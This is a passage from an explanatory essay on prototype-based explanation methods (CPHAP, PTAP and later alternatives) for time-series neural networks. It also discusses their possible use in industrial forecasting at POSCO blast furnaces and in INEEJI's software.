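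This objection applies more to CPHAP than to PTAP, because PTAP's feature vectors include moderate activations. But PTAP still collects only subsequences that strongly activate at least one channel.

PTAP may have a different problem with combinations. Bäuerle and colleagues point out that an activation of 1 in one channel may matter as much to the next layer as an activation of 10 in another, so they divide each channel's activations by its largest absolute value. Without a similar step, channels with large values would dominate PTAP's inner products. For example, if two subsequences have the features (10, 1) and (10, 0), the first has an inner product of 101 with itself and 100 with the other. The second channel hardly affects the similarity, even though it is fully active in one subsequence and inactive in the other.

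The image experiments don't show how much information CPHAP or PTAP loses in practice, because images are not time series. Bäuerle and colleagues discard the position of each activation so that they can group pictures regardless of where an object appears. Doing the same with a furnace trace would remove information about when events happened, which CPHAP and PTAP keep.

Choi's group later moved from single channels to sets of neurons. Chang, Dahee Kwon and Choi presented the Relaxed Decision Region at the AI conference AAAI 2024. The method records only whether each neuron is active or inactive for a given input, as a row of ones and zeros that Chang calls a configuration. The distance between two inputs is the number of neurons whose states differ. For example, the configurations 0101100 and 0111010 differ in three places, so their distance is 3.

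To explain one input, the method finds the input's nearest neighbours by this distance and takes a sample of other inputs for contrast. It then selects a small set of neurons whose states the input shares with its neighbours but not with the contrasting sample. All inputs with those states form the region. In one example, a network classifies a picture of a French bulldog as a Saluki, a slender hunting dog. The region suggests that the dog's long, thin legs led to the misclassification.

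This approach can find a concept that no single neuron represents, which CPHAP cannot do. But it treats barely active and very active neurons the same, so it loses the information about activation strength that the earlier methods rely on. Chang's examples are photographs. With sensor data, the user would still get only a set of unnamed shapes from the region.

### Tests with users and on more data

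An explanation can reflect a network accurately and still be useless to its reader. Theissler and colleagues describe a study in which two medical doctors judged explanations of heart recordings. The method highlighted separate points, which the doctors considered medically meaningless because they didn't cover entire intervals. With another data set, the doctors judged about half of the explanations correct. The heart-recording result supports a main idea behind CPHAP and PTAP, that experts need continuous stretches, but it doesn't show that these methods would choose the right ones.

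Other studies have asked more people simpler questions. Theissler and colleagues mention a study in which 194 participants found explanations based on segments of a series helpful. Bäuerle and colleagues asked eight machine-learning practitioners to write short titles for groups of images, and the titles mostly agreed. The researchers warn that people can agree on what a group shows even when the network has learned something else.

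In *Example or Prototype?* (2022), Obermair and colleagues report a user study of explanations for time-series classifiers. They argue that researchers should test and optimise explanations for the people who will use them, and they plan to apply their work to particle accelerators. The choice in their title also applies to PTAP's real examples and CPHAP's constructed averages. To compare the two, researchers could show engineers the patterns for a channel and ask which of several new stretches would activate it. They could check the answers against the network, so the test would measure whether the patterns help people predict its behaviour, not just whether people like them.

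TSProto, a later prototype method, set a higher standard for testing. The software directory Ecosyste.ms lists it as a tool that explains trained time-series classifiers through prototypes and rules. Its developers tested it on 61 public data sets and asked 17 experts to evaluate it. Like CPHAP and PTAP, it leaves the original classifier unchanged, so its broader testing reflects greater effort rather than an easier problem.

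ProtoTSNet builds prototypes into the classifier, so their effect on accuracy can be measured. Małkus and colleagues gave the network two prototypes for each of 15 classes of hand movement and examined all 30. In some classes, the two prototypes covered almost the same part of the same training example. In others, they came from different parts of one example or showed entirely different movements. Using two prototypes per class also slightly reduced accuracy. Adding prototypes to PTAP doesn't change the classifier's accuracy, so accuracy can't be used to judge whether PTAP's prototypes are good.

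No published experiment appears to compare CPHAP or PTAP directly with these later methods. Theissler and colleagues describe the KAIST work in their survey but don't test it. They place it among methods that use stretches taken directly from the data, which fits PTAP's prototypes better than CPHAP's averages. They also warn that subsequences can still be hard to interpret, and that methods with fixed-length segments can miss relevant patterns if the length is wrong. In CPHAP and PTAP, the receptive field sets that length, so a user who wants shorter or longer patterns has to look at a different layer or train a different network.

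## What the record shows about industrial forecasting

Choi's industrial work began before either prototype method existed. According to his CV, the steelmaker POSCO gave him an award in July 2017 for using deep learning to estimate the temperature of molten iron in a blast furnace. The first CPHAP preprint appeared almost three years later, so the original furnace model cannot have used the method.

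### Furnaces, boilers and refineries

A blast furnace runs day and night, and its interior is hard to observe. POSCO's *Blast Furnace Anatomy #2* (2019) describes changes to the No. 2 furnace at the company's Pohang steelworks. Workers used to measure the temperature manually every two hours. By 2019, a sensor recorded it continuously, and a deep-learning system predicted it an hour ahead and adjusted the furnace.

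POSCO credits the smart furnace with 240 extra tons of molten iron a day. But the system also used camera images to control how ore and coke entered the furnace, so the temperature forecasts may account for only part of the gain. POSCO mentions work with "top university researchers" but doesn't name them. The link to Choi comes from his own pages, where he states that the World Economic Forum selected his joint project with POSCO as a "Lighthouse Factory" in July 2019. POSCO has since extended the approach. KED Global reported in *POSCO restarts furnace after upgrade with smart system* (2024) that the company restarted a furnace at Pohang in June 2024 after a $382 million upgrade that included a deep-learning system.

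There is less public evidence for the boiler work. Choi's CV lists an award from the utility Korea East-West Power in April 2019 for "Deep Learning based Diagnosis of Coal-Fired Boiler" and first place in the utility's AI competition on electricity generation in December 2020. The awards suggest that the utility valued the work, but they don't show how accurate the diagnoses were. Diagnosis often means choosing among known faults. If the boiler model did that, it was a classifier, and CPHAP and PTAP would suit it better than they suit the furnace model.

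INEEJI, Choi's company, sells software that predicts and optimises industrial processes. MWC Barcelona's company profile, *INEEJI Co., Ltd*, describes "explainable AI–based prediction and control" for steel, cement, oil refining, petrochemicals and batteries. 진 (2026), in *인이지, 내년 '초격차 기술 특례'로 코스닥 두드린다*, reports that INEEJI's customers include Korea's six largest cement makers, among them Ssangyong C&E and Asia Cement, as well as Japanese steelmakers. The company hopes to list on Korea's KOSDAQ stock exchange in 2027.

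INEEJI's published results come mostly from Choi. In Asia Economy's *From Mass Production to the Era of AI-driven Ultra-Precision*, he credits the company with helping to improve diesel quality at SK Energy and to reduce variation in KG Steel's cold-rolled sheets. Choi's slides for a 2025 talk, in *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, include a refinery where quality results arrived too late for real-time control. He claims a 75% lower prediction error there, but the slides give no baseline, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

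### Why an operator wants a reason

The same forecast can call for different responses, depending on what caused it. Suppose the system predicts that iron now at 1,500 degrees will fall to 1,470 within the hour. The operator can inject more coal to heat the furnace, which is sensible if the furnace really is cooling, perhaps because damp material went in. If a sensor has failed, the extra coal could overheat a furnace that isn't cooling. And if the operator already added coal two hours ago and the heat hasn't reached the iron yet, adding more could make the iron too hot.

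OnePredict, another Korean industrial AI company, describes the same demand. Its technology chief told 안 (2026), in *원프레딕트 "사람은 목표만 제시하는 AI 자율공장 2028년 구현*, that workers may ask what to fix when an AI system reports that a machine has failed.

In his 2025 slides, Choi argues that conventional explanation methods fall short because they only rank the inputs by importance. His medical example also gives a reason for the ranking, which is that the vital signs changed sharply from the previous readings. In the Asia Economy interview, he says that skilled factory workers, not AI, should be the "main players", and that AI can preserve the know-how of retiring experts.

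This is a plausible case from someone who also sells the product. Neither the slides nor the interview includes results from a plant that ran the same forecasts with and without explanations, the comparison that would show whether explanations improve operators' decisions.

The kind of explanation plants need may also change as they automate. OnePredict plans for people to approve each change the AI proposes until early 2027, then only to supervise, and by 2028 only to set production goals. An operator who approves changes needs a reason within minutes. In an automated plant, the main reader of explanations would be an engineer who checks the model every few weeks. A catalogue of prototypes takes time to study, so it suits the engineer better.

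### Whether companies use the prototype methods

There is no clear public record of POSCO or INEEJI using CPHAP or PTAP in their systems. POSCO's 2019 account, INEEJI's profile and the text of Choi's 2025 slides don't mention either method, although the slides cover many of the group's other techniques. The KDD paper on PTAP lists INEEJI as one of Choi's affiliations. Companies rarely publish the details of their software, so private use remains possible.

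One INEEJI product does use a similar idea. According to MWC Barcelona, operators can search process data in ordinary language and retrieve similar past cases. Like PTAP, the product shows users real stretches of data. But a search for similar data need not involve the forecasting model, so unlike PTAP, it may group two periods that the model processes differently.

### What carries over to a forecasting network

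Much of the method would work unchanged for forecasting, because setting a threshold for each channel, tracing active nodes back to the input and selecting prototypes don't require class labels. These steps do need a network with limited receptive fields. In a transformer, a common alternative to the CNN, a node can usually draw on the entire input, so the "active stretch" would be the whole series.

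Even convolutional forecasters can produce awkwardly long prototypes. Many use dilated filters, which skip over readings to reach further back. Ten layers of two-step filters, with gaps that double from 1 to 512 steps, give a receptive field of 1,024 steps. At one reading a minute, each prototype from the last layer would be about 17 hours long.

The channel-class matrix has no direct equivalent because a forecaster has no classes. A natural substitute is the channel's effect on the predicted value. An investigator could hold channel *k* at its average activation, run the network again and see how the forecast changes. For a group *G* of inputs that share a prototype, the average effect on the forecast *h* steps ahead is

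$$E_{k,h}(G) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x \in G}\left(\hat{y}_h(x) - \hat{y}_h^{(-k)}(x)\right)$$

where $\hat{y}_h(x)$ is the normal forecast and $\hat{y}_h^{(-k)}(x)$ is the forecast with the channel held constant. Suppose two inputs contain the same steep drop. The network predicts 1,470 and 1,476 degrees normally, and 1,482 and 1,484 with the channel held constant. The differences are −12 and −8, so the channel lowers the forecast by 10 degrees on average when it detects this drop.

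The calculation has to be done separately for each prototype and each forecast horizon. A channel's effect could average to zero across all inputs if it lowers the forecast after a drop and raises it after a bump. Choi's group already uses a related test on image networks. His 2025 slides describe muting one neuron and measuring how much another neuron's activation changes.

PTAP's relevance plots also need an adjustment. If LRP starts from a forecast of 1,470 degrees, it divides all 1,470 among the inputs, and most of that is the furnace's normal level. The operator wants to know why the forecast is 30 degrees below normal. Training the network to predict the change in temperature instead of the level would largely solve this.

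Another option is to turn the forecast into a classification. Choi's group did this in a hospital project on acute kidney injury, where the model predicts whether a patient will develop the condition within 48 hours. A furnace model could likewise predict whether the iron's temperature will fall below 1,470 degrees within the hour. Both prototype methods, including the channel-class matrix, would then apply to a suitable CNN without changes. But a fall to 1,469 degrees would count as the same event as a fall to 1,400.

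A forecasting model also has to make predictions when nothing unusual is happening. CPHAP and PTAP use only the top 5% of each channel's activations, so they might explain forecasts around sharp events but explain little about forecasts for quiet periods.

### Choosing examples that matter

A set of prototypes can represent the data well and still omit what an operator most needs to see. Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for time-series prediction models in *INSIGHTS*. They argue that earlier ways of summarising a model through examples rely on class labels or on quantities specific to reinforcement learning, and don't transfer directly to prediction.

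Their method scores every moment in the data for importance. The default scores are high for steep trends, values outside a normal range and sudden departures from the recent trend. For each score in turn, the method takes the top candidates and adds the one least like the examples already chosen. It measures similarity with dynamic time warping, which allows for differences in timing, so a surge counts as similar to the same surge a moment later.

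Eini Porat and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 synthetic series that contained four types of labelled event. They compared it with random choice, ProtoDash (which weights its prototypes) and MMD-critic (the method of Kim and colleagues that PTAP adapts). The table shows the share of event types that appeared in summaries of different sizes.

| Method | 6 examples | 8 examples | 10 examples |
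|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| MMD-critic | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| ProtoDash | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| INSIGHTS with time warping | 100% | 100% | 100% |

MMD-critic's six examples contained no events. This suggests that PTAP could also miss events, but it does not test PTAP, because Eini Porat and colleagues had MMD-critic choose from windows across the whole data set, whereas PTAP chooses only among stretches that strongly activate a channel. If a channel has learned to detect surges, PTAP's pool will contain many of them; otherwise, PTAP will miss them too.

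The comparison also favours INSIGHTS because the labelled events were gradual changes, sudden surges and out-of-range values, which are almost exactly what its scores detect. This match is an advantage in a plant where engineers already know which events matter, but it helps less with a pattern nobody thought to score.

Memory was also an obstacle. ProtoDash and MMD-critic failed to finish on 120 overnight recordings of brain activity, or even on 30% of them, using a server with 500 gigabytes of memory. A furnace sensor read once a minute yields about 525,600 windows a year, and a full similarity matrix for them would take 2.2 terabytes. Keeping only the top 5% of windows for a single channel would cut this to about 5.5 gigabytes, so PTAP's filter could make the problem manageable for an investigator who works through one channel at a time.

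Eini Porat and colleagues then tested whether the examples helped people. They showed 103 participants six examples of a simple stock-price model's forecasts and asked them to pick, from three options, the same model's forecasts on new data. Participants who saw INSIGHTS examples were right 77% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw ProtoDash examples and the 33% expected from guessing. The gap between the two methods could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but both groups clearly learned something about the model from the examples.

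Three intensive-care clinicians reviewed summaries of a model that predicts heart rate. One correctly noticed that the model relied heavily on the three most recent readings, but the clinicians still wanted to know which inputs had driven a particular prediction. A furnace operator would probably want the same information. INSIGHTS can't provide it because it doesn't examine the model's internal workings, but prototypes combined with relevance scores might.

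### Sensors, delays and changing conditions

POSCO's furnace system uses more than 1,000 types of data. If 1,000 sensors each give a reading every minute, a one-hour prototype contains 60,000 numbers, and no one can take in 1,000 charts at once. What one reading means often depends on others. A falling temperature may be harmless if the operator has just reduced the flow of hot air, but worrying otherwise. Asia Economy's *Robot Stands by the Blast Furnace, AI Sits in the Control Room* makes a similar point, reporting that several warning signs appear together when equipment at POSCO fails.

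INSIGHTS doesn't solve this, because it scores each sensor separately and ignores interactions. A better starting point may be a network whose filters each take input from only a few related sensors. Choi's CV lists a 2018 paper on such grouped convolutional networks for series with many variables. A prototype for an early channel in one of these networks would have a handful of traces instead of a thousand, though deeper layers may mix the groups again.

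Delays create a different problem. Suppose a change in the raw material lowers the iron's temperature four hours later. A channel with a one-hour receptive field can respond to the drop, but that hour would not include the change that caused it, so the channel's prototype would show the operator only a symptom. A longer receptive field would include the cause, along with four hours of unrelated events. If the delay also varies from day to day, CPHAP's averaging would blur the cause, while a real example from PTAP would at least show it clearly.

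Korean manufacturers struggle with AI whose performance declines as their processes change, according to 김 (2026) in *공장이 원하는 AI 따로 있다…산업 특화 AI 경쟁 본격화*. The thresholds and prototypes would become outdated along with the model. After a plant changes fuel, a channel that used to exceed its threshold 5% of the time might do so 30% of the time, or never. An engineer could watch for such changes by tracking that percentage or using MMD to measure how far this month's features have moved from those in the training data. Either would show that new inputs produce different features in the network, but not whether its forecasts have become worse.

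### The group's other routes

Choi's group has also worked on explanation and accurate prediction without PTAP. With the online bank KakaoBank, it worked on making explanations faster. Some explanation methods measure an input's importance by replacing it with values from reference cases, called baselines, and may need hundreds or thousands of these. AlphaGalileo's *KAIST-KakaoBank Speeds Up 'Explainable AI' by 11 Times* describes ABSQR, a method that uses matrix factorisation to find a few baselines that contain most of the information, then reuses their precalculated weights for similar new cases.

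In tests on standard data sets from areas such as finance and marketing, ABSQR was 8.5 times faster on average than using all the baselines. At best, it kept 93.5% of the explanations' accuracy, so the typical loss may be larger. Choosing a few baselines resembles choosing prototypes, but the baselines are points of comparison and don't show the user what a channel detects. The method could still be useful to a plant that needs explanations in real time.

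The forecasting model xPatch, which Artyom Stitsyuk and Choi presented at AAAI 2025, is designed for accuracy and doesn't use prototypes. It uses exponential smoothing to split a series into a slow trend and a seasonal remainder, then processes them in separate streams. In the basic form of this smoothing, each new trend value is a weighted average of the latest reading and the previous trend value. If the trend is at 1,500 degrees and the latest reading is 1,490, a weight of 0.3 on that reading moves the trend to 1,497 and leaves −7 in the remainder. An operator can learn something about the data from this split, but not why the model expects a further fall.

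The group's weather research comes closer to the question behind CPHAP. In a 2025 *PLOS Climate* study, the group looked for concepts inside a radar-based forecasting model. This applies the search for learned patterns to a forecaster rather than a classifier. But a weather model is easier to interpret than a furnace model, because radar produces maps and meteorologists already have names for many of the shapes on them.

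The kidney project is the closest of these to Choi's idea of a useful explanation, because it attaches a medical reason to each important input. In the tests in his slides, the model caught 71% of cases, and 38% of its alerts were correct. Four physicians caught 77% of cases, with 28% of their alerts correct, and two specialists caught 32%, with 47% correct. These figures show that the model's predictions are competitive with those of doctors, but not whether its reasons help doctors decide when to trust an alert.
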